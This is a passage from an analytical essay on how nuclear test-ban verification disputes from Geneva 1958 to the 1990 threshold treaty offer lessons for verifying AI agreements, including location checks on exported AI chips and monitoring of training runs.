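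The science advisers treated the problem as one that engineers could fix. They suggested increasing the seismographs at each post from ten to 100 and adding unmanned stations between the posts. Averaging the readings from each post's larger set of seismographs would cancel more of the random noise and make the signal about three times clearer, because clarity improves with the square root of the number of instruments. They told the December meeting that careful changes of this kind "could restore or even better the effectiveness" of the Geneva design.

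The Atomic Energy Commission drew a different conclusion from the same data and proposed, in a letter dated a week before the meeting, that the United States seek to ban only atmospheric tests and leave underground tests for later. Once the data were public, members of Congress and officials spoke out against a comprehensive ban. Jacobson and Stein say that some had opposed it from the start and now claimed that the data proved them right, while others seem to have changed their minds. The talks also slowed. After agreeing on four treaty articles in their first 28 meetings, the negotiators agreed on none in the next 43.

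The data clearly helped the opponents, but it is hard to say by how much. The Atomic Energy Commission and the Defense Department had argued in August 1958, before Hardtack II, that a test ban on its own would endanger the country. Yet neither objected strongly in January 1959, when Eisenhower stopped insisting that a ban depend on other disarmament measures. Jacobson and Stein suggest that the two agencies thought an adequate treaty was unlikely in any case.

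In March 1959 another government panel, under the scientist Lloyd Berkner, backed repairing the system. It reported that unmanned stations 170 kilometres apart in earthquake regions could identify 98 percent of one-kiloton events, far better than the experts had promised. It also recommended a large research programme, which the government funded. But the denser network would have put many more foreign instruments on Soviet soil, and the Soviet Union was already resisting the ones in the original plan. On 13 April Eisenhower proposed banning only tests in the oceans and in the atmosphere up to 50 kilometres, but Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, refused.

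### Hiding an explosion in a cavity

While officials were still arguing about Hardtack II, physicists at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, raised a second difficulty, which was that a bomb set off in a large underground cavity would be harder to detect. Barth says that Edward Teller, the leading scientific opponent of a ban, suggested they study the question. A bomb in a tight hole crushes the rock around it and sends out a strong seismic wave. In a large enough cavity, the pressure on the walls is so much lower that the rock springs back undamaged, and the wave is weaker. Physicists call this decoupling. Albert Latter of RAND calculated that it could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300, so a 300-kiloton explosion, 20 times the size of the Hiroshima bomb, might look like a one-kiloton explosion.

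Nobody had tried exploding a nuclear bomb in a cavity, and estimates of the effect varied widely. The Berkner panel thought a cavity could probably reduce the apparent yield by a factor of ten. Small chemical explosions in 1960 supported the theory but suggested the true factor was below 300. In 1963 Romney was still telling Congress that the factor might be 200.

Frank Press, a seismologist who had been one of the American delegates, put the cost of digging the cavity at $5 million to $20 million in 1960. In *Scientific Aspects of the Nuclear Test Ban*, he wrote that he thought a hole for a five-kiloton explosion would take about two years to excavate. He believed a determined country could probably do it but would struggle to keep so large a project secret from intelligence agents. The United States expected to need a year and $3.2 million to make a cavity for a test of only 100 tons. By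 1965 it had spent more than that amount and had not started building the cavity. Richards and Zavales conclude that decoupling is much less practical than people believed in 1963.

Negotiators could not wait for that answer. The Soviets asked why a country that wanted a treaty would spend money on finding ways around it. In 1960 the Soviets agreed to joint research on detection but refused to include any decoupling tests, saying it was immoral to look for better ways to hide explosions. Press thought the treaty would remain in doubt until somebody did those tests. The only proposal he mentioned that might detect a decoupled explosion was Bethe's network of unmanned stations a few hundred kilometres apart, which the Soviet position also ruled out.

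This episode doesn't follow the four steps exactly, because it involved no new measurements. A calculation was enough to undermine confidence in the network, and the experiments that could have limited the damage took years. Proposals for verifying AI are open to the same kind of attack, because anyone can describe a clever way of cheating and it may take a long time to find out whether it would work.

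### The deadlock in Technical Working Group 2

For most of 1959 the Soviet Union refused to discuss the Hardtack II data. In November it agreed to another meeting of scientists, Technical Working Group 2. Many of the participants, including Fedorov and Fisk, had been at Geneva the year before. Barth's account, which draws on the verbatim records, shows that the Americans came to update the 1958 estimates, while Fedorov came to defend them and treated the Geneva report as binding.

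The Americans and Soviets argued first about instruments. The Americans had recorded the new tests with Benioff seismographs, which they considered the best available. The Soviets objected that the Geneva report had specified a slightly different instrument, and that the new data therefore did not show how the Geneva system would perform. Fisk replied that no existing seismograph, including the Soviet ones, met the specification.

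The argument about which readings to use was more serious. Seismic waves bend as they pass through the Earth, so stations between roughly 1,000 and 2,000 kilometres from an explosion, in what seismologists call the shadow zone, receive weak signals or none. Yuri Riznichenko, a Soviet seismologist, wanted to leave out readings from a similar band of distances, along with those from two Californian stations whose readings seemed consistently low. Romney and the statistician John Tukey insisted on using all the data and accused the Soviets of discarding readings that didn't suit them. For Blanca, the American average magnitude was 4.8 and the Soviet average was 5.1.

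Each side then fitted a formula to its own numbers. With M for magnitude and Y for yield in kilotons, the American formula was

M = 3.65 + log Y

and the Soviet one was

M = 4.2 + (2/3) log Y

The logarithm of 1 is zero, so a one-kiloton explosion has a magnitude of 3.65 under the American formula and 4.2 under the Soviet one. Romney seems to have sometimes used another formula, the one with a constant of 3.9 given earlier. The table compares the American and Soviet formulas with ones that seismologists published decades later for rock at the Nevada test site and the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan. The magnitude scales may not match exactly, so small differences mean little.

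| Yield | American formula, 1959 | Soviet formula, 1959 | Nevada, published 1981 | Kazakhstan, published 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | 3.65 | 4.20 | 3.92 | 4.45 |
| 5 kilotons | 4.35 | 4.67 | 4.49 | 4.97 |
| 20 kilotons | 4.95 | 5.07 | 4.97 | 5.43 |

The two 1959 formulas agree at about 45 kilotons and differ more as explosions get smaller. At one kiloton they differ by 0.55 in magnitude, so by the rule of thumb used above, one formula implies 3.5 times as many earthquakes of at least that size as the other. The Americans estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year were stronger than a one-kiloton explosion. Dividing by 3.5 gives about 7,100, close to the 7,400 the Soviets first proposed. Their final report lowered the number to 3,000, which the formulas alone cannot explain. The experts of 1958 had estimated 10,000.

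These numbers mattered because they affected how many suspicious events inspectors would have to deal with. If a network failed to identify one event in ten, there would be 300 a year by the Soviet figures and 2,500 by the American ones. A government could present the first number as manageable and the second as hopeless, although both came from records of the same few explosions.

The later formula puts the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion in Nevada almost exactly halfway between the two sides' estimates. For Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union would do much of its testing, even the Soviet formula gave too low a magnitude, so explosions there would be easier to detect than either delegation believed.

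The scientists disagreed on other subjects too. Bethe, who supported a test ban, and Albert Latter, who opposed one, together presented the theory of decoupling. Some Soviet scientists replied that a cavity would make no difference or might even strengthen the signal. Richards and Zavales say the Soviets eventually accepted the theory but doubted it would work in practice, whereas Barth says they rejected it as speculation. The two sides also disagreed about what should trigger an inspection. The Soviets wanted positive signs of an explosion, but the Western delegates said no such signs were yet known.

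Fedorov complained that the dispute over magnitudes was "boiling down to horse-trading". In December the group gave up on a joint conclusion and attached separate Soviet, British and American statements to its report. Barth found that every scientist's position matched his nationality, although the Americans disagreed among themselves about whether a ban was a good idea. He found no instructions telling the American scientists to disagree with the Soviets, and no evidence that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments. With so little data, each side could reach the answer its government preferred without being dishonest.

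### What later tests showed

Thirty years of underground testing gave seismologists the data the experts had lacked in 1958. Richards and Zavales used those data to check Romney's 1959 testimony and found it far too pessimistic. Romney had expected 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China that nobody could distinguish from a five-kiloton explosion. By the early 1970s it was clear that the true number was about zero.

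Romney's estimate depended on several assumptions that all made monitoring look harder than it was:

- He assumed about 20,000 earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or above. The modern figure is about 7,500.
- He thought a dense global network could reliably detect events down to a magnitude of 4 to 4.5. The modern figure is 3 to 3.5, even with fewer stations.
- He took a magnitude of 4.75 to mean an explosion of about 19 kilotons. It later turned out to mean about 10 kilotons in Nevada and only 2.5 in Kazakhstan.

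Richards and Zavales estimate that the Geneva system, which was never built, could have monitored the whole world down to about magnitude 3. In 1963 the United States had wanted a threshold of magnitude 4, at which signals are ten times stronger. By the formula for Kazakhstan, even magnitude 4 corresponds to an explosion of only a quarter of a kiloton, if the formula holds for explosions that small.

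The officials who lost confidence in the network in 1959 therefore acted on weak evidence, as the experts had when they recommended it. They replaced an estimate based on one explosion with one based on two to five, and many of them treated the second as settled. Even a careful estimate in 1959 would have been too pessimistic, because nobody had yet worked out how to identify explosions by comparing different kinds of seismic wave. But the estimates had wide margins of error, so the officials should have doubted the new figures as much as the old ones.

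New data sometimes made the problem look harder. In December 1961 the United States fired Gnome, a three-kiloton explosion in salt in New Mexico. Its signal was stronger than that of the five-kiloton Logan test, which was good news for monitoring. But seismologists using records from distant stations placed it 130 kilometres underground, when its true depth was about 350 metres. Under rules the Soviet Union had proposed the year before, anything deeper than 60 kilometres would have counted as an earthquake, and inspectors could not have visited the site.

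In the last step of the argument, governments drop an idea that could have worked. Low confidence in seismic monitoring did help keep underground tests out of the 1963 treaty. According to Bacher, some people had concluded by early 1962 that even research on detection was a waste of time.

Yet negotiations over the network continued for several years after the bad news. In 1960 the two sides were still bargaining over its first phase, for which the United States wanted 47 posts and the Soviet Union 68. In August 1962 the United States and Britain proposed another comprehensive treaty, with a simpler monitoring system made up largely of stations that each country would run itself. By then American scientists expected only 10 to 15 unidentified events a year in the Soviet Union above a magnitude of 4.75, down from an earlier estimate of 60 to 100. The Soviet Union still rejected the treaty,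 because it allowed foreign inspectors.

Better estimates therefore did not save the comprehensive ban, which suggests that bad estimates were not the only obstacle. If the experts had said nothing in 1958, they would have avoided embarrassment, but the Soviet Union would still have objected to inspectors and the Atomic Energy Commission would still have opposed a ban. A report that compared three designs, as Fisk wanted, might have held up better after Hardtack II. The new data would have changed the ranking of the designs, and negotiators could have moved to a denser network without admitting that the experts had been wrong.

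### Location checks on exported chips

No government has yet adopted a system for verifying an AI agreement, so new data cannot discredit one in quite this way. The closest case is a dispute in the United States over location checks on exported AI chips. American law forbids the sale of the most advanced chips to China, but smugglers buy them in other countries and send them on. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) puts the number smuggled at tens of thousands a year. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of AI servers to China.

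In May 2025 members of both houses of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exporters to track where their chips are. The act would enforce one country's rules rather than verify an agreement, but a treaty that limited AI training might use the same technique to confirm that chips were still in their declared data centres. If location checks are discredited now, negotiators may find it hard to propose them later.

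#### What a location check can show

The toughest option in the bill is a signal that the chip sends when it comes online. Suppose a company in Malaysia has declared a set of chips, and a server in Singapore times their replies as described earlier. A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Mainland China is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there. The check doesn't need to be very precise, which makes it easier than many other mechanisms proposed for AI.

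A missing or late reply is harder to interpret. The chip might be in China, but it might also be broken, in storage or on a slow network. If the United States tracked a million exported chips and 1 percent of them failed to reply on time for innocent reasons (both numbers are assumptions), officials would have 10,000 cases to explain. That is not far below the number of chips that smugglers are thought to move in a year. Officials would have much the same difficulty as the Geneva experts had with earthquakes. Nobody has published data on how often chips would fail to reply on time for innocent reasons.

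#### How the bill changed

The original bill was fairly specific. It gave the government 180 days to have chips "outfitted with chip security mechanisms that implement location verification", as quoted in TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. By July 2025 the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) had extended the deadline to a year and required only that the mechanisms "secure" the chips, so they no longer had to be part of the hardware. An August amendment, also published by the House Rules Committee (2025), called for a mechanism that "permits" location verification. The version the House Rules Committee (2026) published the following June called for "reliable verification" of whether anyone had illegally diverted a chip.

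The bill initially came close to committing to a particular design but ended up much closer to stating a goal. As of November 2026, exporters could meet it through facility inspections, company statements or signals from the chips. That makes the bill harder to discredit, since no single method has to succeed. But it sets no numerical standard for "reliable", so legislators have put off deciding how many smuggled chips the checks must catch.

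#### Objections from the industry

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips in question, at first denied there was a problem. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* contrasted that remark with reports of traders openly selling banned chips at a market in Shenzhen. On 3 December 2026 Huang told a Senate committee that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026).

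The industry has also questioned whether the checks would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia seems to have been more confident in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) cites an interview with Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, in which he recalled Nvidia's representatives saying, "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster wants the bill to pass and has nothing from Nvidia in writing, and the company did not respond to questions about his account. Still, Nvidia already sells a similar tool. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) notes that the tool, announced in December 2025, lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips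 are in. Nvidia would not say whether it could prevent smuggling.

Other critics think the checks would do harm even if they worked. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that hackers could exploit the new features. DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to track chips, but argues that a government order would make foreign buyers suspect American control. Some companies disagree. In a letter described in ProPakistani's *US to Location Track AI Chips to Prevent China Exports* (2026), they said better verification could bring faster export approvals and larger sales.

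At Geneva in 1958, the supporters of verification claimed too much, and new data undercut their claims. In the chip dispute, the critics' claims have held up worse so far. Huang has admitted that smuggling happens, and if Foster is right, Nvidia's engineers never thought that the checks were impossible. Congress has not dropped the idea either. In November, senators were considering adding three chip bills, including the Chip Security Act, to the annual defence bill. After Huang's testimony, lawmakers fast-tracked a package of new export controls (The Business Times, *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

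The supporters have not yet had to defend any results, though. Nobody has published a large trial in which skilled attackers tried to defeat the checks, and the pilots described earlier involve only a few machines. If Congress makes the checks compulsory and smugglers get around them within a year, the industry association will be able to say it gave fair warning.

#### China's suspicions

The Chinese government has a different objection. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a chip the company designed to comply with American export rules. The regulator cited calls in the United States to put tracking features in chips. Nvidia said its chips had no back doors.

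No trial of the technology will remove that suspicion, because China objects to who controls the checks. A signal that reveals a chip's location to the American government would look like spying to a Chinese buyer, however accurate it was. The American bill's softer wording does not help, since the United States would still do the checking. The Soviet Union similarly regarded foreign inspectors as spies, regardless of what seismographs could detect.

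The four-step argument leaves out this risk. Location checks could work perfectly and still be useless for an agreement with China if Chinese officials first encounter them as a way to enforce American export controls. China might accept the same technique from an international body, or in a form its own engineers had helped build, but the American bill provides for neither.

#### Weaknesses in cryptography

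A new finding could also damage several AI verification mechanisms at once, for example if mathematicians found a way to break one of the algorithms that computers use to sign or hash data.

Chips sign their location reports and other attestations with secret keys, and a check is worthless if an outsider can forge the signature. The network taps described earlier rely on hashes, so an operator who could find two sets of data with the same hash could show inspectors the wrong one. If the algorithm behind one of these systems were broken, engineers could probably switch a tap to a new one without much trouble. Chips already in use might be harder to fix if the algorithm were built into the hardware, and opponents of location checks could point to a real flaw until somebody replaced the chips.

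## Who decides when verification is good enough

Calling a verification proposal premature implies that the mechanism falls short of some standard, but that standard can't be derived from technical measurements. A seismologist can calculate that a network would detect 90 percent of explosions above a certain size. Whether a government can accept missing the other 10 percent depends on what it thinks a rival could gain from a secret test and how badly it wants the agreement. A study of verification from SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, treats what a system can detect as a technological issue and whether that is enough as a political one, and adds that total certainty is unobtainable.

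Verification is adequate when it gives a government enough confidence to sign or ratify a treaty. American governments have required more confidence over time, even as their monitoring instruments improved.

### Adequate, effective and foolproof

Nancy Gallagher's *Re-thinking the Unthinkable* (2019) describes three standards that Americans have applied to nuclear agreements. In the first decade of the Cold War, the United States wanted proof that inspections would work before it accepted any limits on weapons, and opponents of all limits demanded "foolproof" verification. In the 1960s, a group of strategists around Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin argued for a looser standard, under which monitoring was "adequate" if it would discourage any violation large enough to matter militarily, or reveal it early enough for the other side to protect itself. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration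 wanted "effective" verification, which came close to the earlier demand for foolproof verification.

These standards reflected different beliefs about the danger of small violations. Schelling and Halperin thought the risk of war depended little on which side had slightly more weapons, so they could tolerate small violations. Reagan's officials thought even a small shift in the military balance towards the Soviet Union could be disastrous.

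Gallagher argues that evidence cannot settle disagreements over whether verification is adequate, because they depend on foreign leaders' intentions and on what deters those leaders. Politics can settle such disagreements for a time, either because one set of beliefs comes to dominate a government or because people with different beliefs back the same measure for different reasons. What counts as adequate verification is in this sense a political settlement, which the next government can reopen.

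It is often hard to tell a political objection from a technical one. Before the US Senate voted down the comprehensive test ban in 1999, senators argued about whether American weapons would stay reliable without tests and whether other countries could test in secret. Gallagher believes that some Republicans would have supported the same treaty from a Republican president, and that other opponents privately wanted the freedom to test again. Such motives are hard to prove, and a senator who had them could still have been right about the risk of secret tests.

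### The dispute over the 150-kiloton limit

The United States signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, in 1974 but did not ratify it until 1990. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) is the fullest critical account of the delay. Both writers had a stake, because van der Vink worked for a consortium of university seismologists that was installing stations in the Soviet Union, and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had set up the first ones.

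The head of the American arms control agency had recommended a limit of 75 kilotons and President Nixon proposed 100, but the defence secretary insisted on at least 150. Seismic stations outside the testing country could have monitored any of the three, so monitoring had little to do with the choice.

Nobody doubted that seismologists could detect and identify explosions this large, but measuring their yield was difficult. American estimates had a "factor of two" uncertainty, meaning that if the Soviet Union set off an explosion of exactly 150 kilotons, 95 percent of estimates would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons, and more than half between 118 and 190.

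Some of this was random scatter and some came from geology. Hot rock beneath Nevada weakens seismic waves, so the same explosion gives a stronger signal in Kazakhstan. Analysts who used the Nevada formula elsewhere would overestimate the yield unless they corrected for this. The formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska in 1965.

The Nixon and Ford administrations found the uncertainty acceptable. They reasoned that they would notice a sustained programme of tests above the limit, and that a single oversized test would give the Soviet Union little military benefit.

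In 1976 US Air Force analysts began reporting Soviet tests well above the 150-kiloton limit. Their scientific advisers agreed the next year that the formula for estimating yields needed a correction for geology, but chose one about half as large as the data indicated, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. The government's formulas were secret, but later formulas for Nevada and Kazakhstan can illustrate the possible effect. If they are extended to 150 kilotons, they differ by about 0.4 in magnitude. An analyst who corrected for half of that would put a legal 150-kiloton test at about 265 kilotons.

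From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. With the best estimate of the correction, a few Soviet tests still appeared to exceed the limit, but all were within the scatter expected if none had exceeded it.

#### How officials described the uncertainty

In 1987 Robert Barker, who led the American negotiators on testing, told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons, the legal limit, might really have been as large as 300. But a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or below, and the same chance of measuring more than 600. The Soviet Union therefore could not count on hiding tests at twice the limit, although Barker's statement made it sound as if it could. If the errors in two such tests were independent, the chance of both measuring within the limit would be under one in 1,600. An error in the correction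 for geology would affect every test at a site, so the actual chance was somewhat higher, but still low.

The following year the director of the arms control agency testified that the United States could not verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt. He treated this lack of precision as evidence of guilt, saying that for that reason "it is likely the Soviets are violating the treaty".

The standard had also risen by more than it seemed. In 1974 "factor of two" described the range that would contain 90 percent of estimates, and by the 1980s it described the range for 95 percent. Van der Vink and Paine put the uncertainty that Nixon accepted at about a factor of 2.5 under the newer definition, and Reagan's officials were rejecting better measurements than those Nixon had accepted.

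Seismologists also knew how to improve the estimates. If each of Z independent methods is accurate to within a factor K, the random uncertainty of all of them together is

F = K^(1/√Z)

so three methods with a factor of two give about 1.5. To reduce the error from geology, the two governments could exchange the true yields of some past tests. The treaty provided for this, but only after ratification. Some senators hesitated to ratify because they doubted the yield estimates, and the estimates stayed doubtful partly because nobody had ratified. The exchange finally took place in 1988.

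#### The cable method and the new rules

President Reagan preferred CORRTEX, a method in which inspectors lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb and measure how quickly the shock wave crushes it. Officials said this was accurate to within a factor of 1.3. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that well-calibrated seismic measurements would be about as accurate. When the two countries tried CORRTEX at an American test that year, it reportedly gave 155 to 163 kilotons, over the legal limit, while Soviet seismologists measured 140.

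CORRTEX only works if inspectors can prepare the site in advance, so it could not have detected secret tests under a complete ban. Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior post at the Defense Department, wrote that some officials saw its limitations as "virtues" because time spent on it would delay such a ban. His account is the best evidence that the technical argument also had this purpose.

The two governments eventually added a verification protocol to the threshold treaty of 1974. It gave each side these rights:

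- For any test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, it could use the cable method, seismic measurements or both.
- For any test above 35 kilotons, it could inspect the site, although above 50 kilotons it had to choose between inspection and the cable.
- If the other side held fewer than two tests above 50 kilotons in a year, it could use the cable on two of that side's largest tests anyway. After five years this fell to one.

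The treaty took effect on 11 December 1990, seven weeks after the Soviet Union's last nuclear test, so American inspectors never applied the new rules to a Soviet explosion.

### The case for stricter checks

Barker's argument about the military value of secret tests was stronger than his statistics. Soviet warheads had become smaller since 1974, and most of those on long-range missiles now had yields of around 500 kilotons, so a secret test at 300 to 450 kilotons would be more useful than before. Both sides had also tested large warheads freely until the limit took effect in 1976, and those results would become less useful as they designed new weapons. Van der Vink and Paine reply that more accurate missiles and better ways of extrapolating from small tests had made large tests less important. Either way, Barker was right that an uncertainty can become less tolerable even if the instruments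 stay the same.

The same uncertainty can also matter more for one country than another. New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification* gives an example from a proposed ban on producing nuclear material for weapons. If China had 200 to 300 weapons, secret material for another 30 would not transform the military balance, but material for just one or two would be very significant for a country with none.

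Reagan's officials also worried about what would happen after they caught a violation, so they wanted evidence strong enough to persuade Congress and the public to respond. Governments may prefer not to find violations of agreements they have worked hard to negotiate. New Paradigms Forum's *Challenges of Knowing and Not Knowing* discusses this incentive to "know less," citing the former United Nations weapons inspector David Kay. A demanding standard of evidence makes it harder for governments to ignore violations.

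The record of nuclear inspections supports strictness too. Mauricio Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failures by the strongest monitoring systems, but some weaker predecessors missed serious violations. International inspectors used to concentrate on sites that governments declared, and Iraq came close to building a bomb at undeclared ones.

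The strict demands got results. The Soviet Union accepted measurements beside its own bombs after resisting foreign inspectors for decades. The Senate approved the treaty 98 to 0, according to The Reagan Vision's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT)*. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the joint experiments of 1988 with leading to ratification. Even van der Vink and Paine accept that the new inspections set a useful precedent.

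These are good reasons for a high standard, but they don't justify refusing data that could show whether a method meets it. In 1987 members of Congress proposed putting 12 American seismic stations in the Soviet Union, and the Soviets seemed willing. The White House rejected the idea while complaining that seismologists had no hard data on Soviet tests.

### Access that reassures one side exposes the other

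Coe and Vaynman (2019), who put less weight on domestic politics, argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it learns than keep the agreement. The second risk arises because inspectors looking for banned weapons also see things that could help their own country win a war.

In their model, one state may try to arm in secret while another watches. Leaving out a factor that discounts future payoffs, the agreement can deter cheating if

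[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitors detect an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the extra value the two states get from an agreement, G is the cheater's gain from success compared with being caught, and k is the cost of an attempt. The model assumes that a successful attempt becomes known at once, so the cheater can lose the agreement's benefits by succeeding as well as by being detected.

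Suppose, for illustration, that S is 10, G is 40 and k is 1. If an attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, monitors need to detect at least 22 percent of unsuccessful attempts. If the chance of success is 20 percent, they need to detect about 63 percent. The faster a state can gain an advantage by cheating, the closer the monitoring has to be.

The inequality sets a minimum level of monitoring, and the danger of exposing secrets sets a maximum. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no agreement is possible unless each state can monitor the other well enough from outside, without its help.

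Coe and Vaynman find this problem in several periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count in the dockyards, but not armies or aircraft. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks were. In the 1990s Iraq obstructed visits to Saddam Hussein's palaces and security offices, even after it had suspended its banned weapons programmes. It feared that inspectors would help the United States overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

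The United States had similar fears about its own secrets. In a 1951 estimate, which Coe and Vaynman quote in an appendix, the CIA warned that thorough inspections would make Soviet concealment harder but increase "the risk of sensitive disclosures by the US". In the early 1980s American negotiators demanded "anytime anywhere" inspections for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but then decided they could not accept them at home. They later proposed access to a single Soviet missile factory, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. The two sides signed the treaty in 1987.

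Coe and Vaynman think domestic opposition is hard to overcome only because each side refuses the access that would satisfy the other side's hawks. This explains the missile treaty well, but not the yield dispute. The Soviet Union was willing to host seismic stations, and the American government declined because many officials objected to a test ban itself. Gallagher's account explains that refusal better.

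### Daley's feedback loop

*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman, 2021) considers how new technology might change the trade-off. Small satellites should make agreements easier because they don't need permission from the country they pass over. Equipment on another country's territory is more acceptable if the host can check what it collects. This is easier with a fixed camera, whose direction and resolution the two sides can agree on, than with a human inspector, whose memory nobody can check. Vaynman expects AI to make it harder for hosts to know what they are revealing, since governments keep their algorithms secret and a rival could infer unknown things from harmless-looking data. Overall, she expects AI monitoring tools to make agreements less likely.

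Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, applies these ideas to agreements about AI in *Proving the Negative* (2026). He imagines the United States and China promising to declare every training run above a compute threshold, and he assumes that both governments want such an agreement.

How much the monitoring would expose depends partly on how closely military and civilian work are mixed. Daley draws on *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), which contrasts easily recognised missiles in silos with biotechnology, where the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons. A large AI cluster is easier to find than a biological weapon, but it may run both commercial products and intelligence work. Someone checking the size of a training run could also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its chips and where its bottlenecks are.

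Daley argues that this sets off a loop:

1. A government fears that monitoring will expose its secrets, so it restricts access.
2. With less access, the other side is less sure that the government is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand a higher standard of verification.
4. The higher standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which makes the fear of spying worse.

Better AI software would help monitors detect violations, but would also help them extract secrets from the same data, including data they had stored for years. An inspected government would have to assume the worst about what future software could find. Daley concludes that "a technically stronger monitor can therefore narrow the space for agreement".

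#### Which links have evidence behind them

There is strong historical evidence that fear of spying leads governments to restrict access, as Britain, Iraq, the Soviet Union and the United States all did. China's suspicion of location checks on chips suggests the same will happen with AI, but no government has yet had to decide how much access to its data centres to allow under a treaty.

Restricted access sometimes leaves more doubt, as it did in Iraq. But at the missile factory, the sensor gave the Americans enough confidence with much less access than they had first demanded.

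The yield dispute is good evidence that opponents use doubt to raise the standard for verification. Nixon and Ford had accepted a larger uncertainty, so doubt alone did not raise the standard. It rose after officials who opposed further limits on testing came to power.

Daley's last link, that a higher standard leads to greater fear of spying, has less support. In the yield dispute, the Americans asked for a cable beside Soviet bombs, and the Soviets agreed. In the missile talks, the Americans dropped their toughest demand when they considered what Soviet inspectors might see in American factories. A government that demands more access usually has to grant it too, which can slow or stop the loop.

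None of these cases shows the full loop. The closest is the delay in exchanging test yields, when poor estimates held up the ratification that would have improved them. But the treaty's terms created that circular problem, which had little to do with spying.

The claim that AI will speed up the loop is conjecture. Daley himself uses that word for whether monitors facing a hostile state could separate evidence of compliance from secrets. The research he cites on measuring leaks covers six narrow verification tasks, far short of a whole treaty.

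The effect could go either way. Better software reduces the access that monitors need, but it also reduces the access that a government can safely give. The room for agreement shrinks only if software improves faster at extracting secrets than at detecting violations. Engineers can influence this by limiting what monitors receive. Under Cankaya's plan for network taps, for example, the verifier would get only hashes and a verdict.

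Baker is more optimistic than Daley about secrecy. Nearly all countries have disclosed where their nuclear power facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. Baker thinks that, with enough preparation, the secrecy problems of AI could become no worse than the nuclear ones. But that preparation includes developing secure ways to inspect chips without exposing private data, which researchers have not finished doing.

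### Waiting for better technology

If opponents can keep raising the standard, scientists cannot protect a proposal just by waiting for the technology to mature. Seismic monitoring was far better in the 1980s than in 1958. In *The Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban*, the seismologist Lynn Sykes (1982) argued that networks could monitor a complete ban with high reliability, even against extreme attempts at evasion. The American government spent the next eight years disputing whether anyone could verify a much weaker treaty.

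The better instruments still helped, because they left opponents with fewer technical objections. By 1993 van der Vink and Paine could argue that progress towards a complete ban depended mainly on whether the United States was willing to stop testing.

An early proposal is especially easy to attack if nobody has agreed on a standard, because critics can present any imaginable way of cheating as fatal. The Geneva experts offered a performance figure in 1958, but Washington never told Fisk whether it was good enough. When physicists raised the problem of decoupling a few months later, the two sides had not agreed on a level of risk to compare it with.

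AI proposals have the same gap. To set a standard for catching an undeclared training run of 10²⁶ operations, governments would have to decide how likely detection should be and how soon it should happen. They would also need rules for adding up the operations in a run split among several companies or countries, and for lowering the threshold as algorithms improved.

How much verification a government demands will depend on what it thinks one secret training run could achieve. Nixon and Ford could tolerate an occasional oversized nuclear test because it would not have changed the balance of power. A government that expects a single training run to give its rival a permanent lead will want nearly foolproof checks, and a government already in the lead may not want an agreement at all. If both sides expect any lead to be brief, a reasonable chance of detection may be enough. Engineers can tell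 governments the chance of detection, but they can't tell them how long a lead would last.

Agreeing on a standard early would make critics say what had changed and how much more certainty they wanted. It would not bind later governments, as Reagan's officials showed.

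## How early numbers and specifications become fixed

An early standard may also stay in place after the evidence no longer supports it. A provisional figure becomes fixed when it turns into a bargaining position or a legal threshold that new evidence cannot easily change. Scientists may have offered it as a first guess, but once governments have argued over it, anyone who wants to change it needs more than new data, because the other side will want something in return.

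Early numbers and specifications can become fixed in at least three ways. A government may treat a technical report as binding, two governments may defend rival numbers in public until neither can change its number without appearing to lose, or lawmakers may write a threshold into a statute or treaty. The test-ban talks only partly support the worry, because several numbers changed when better data arrived and the one that changed least had never been based on data.

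### The Geneva report as a binding text

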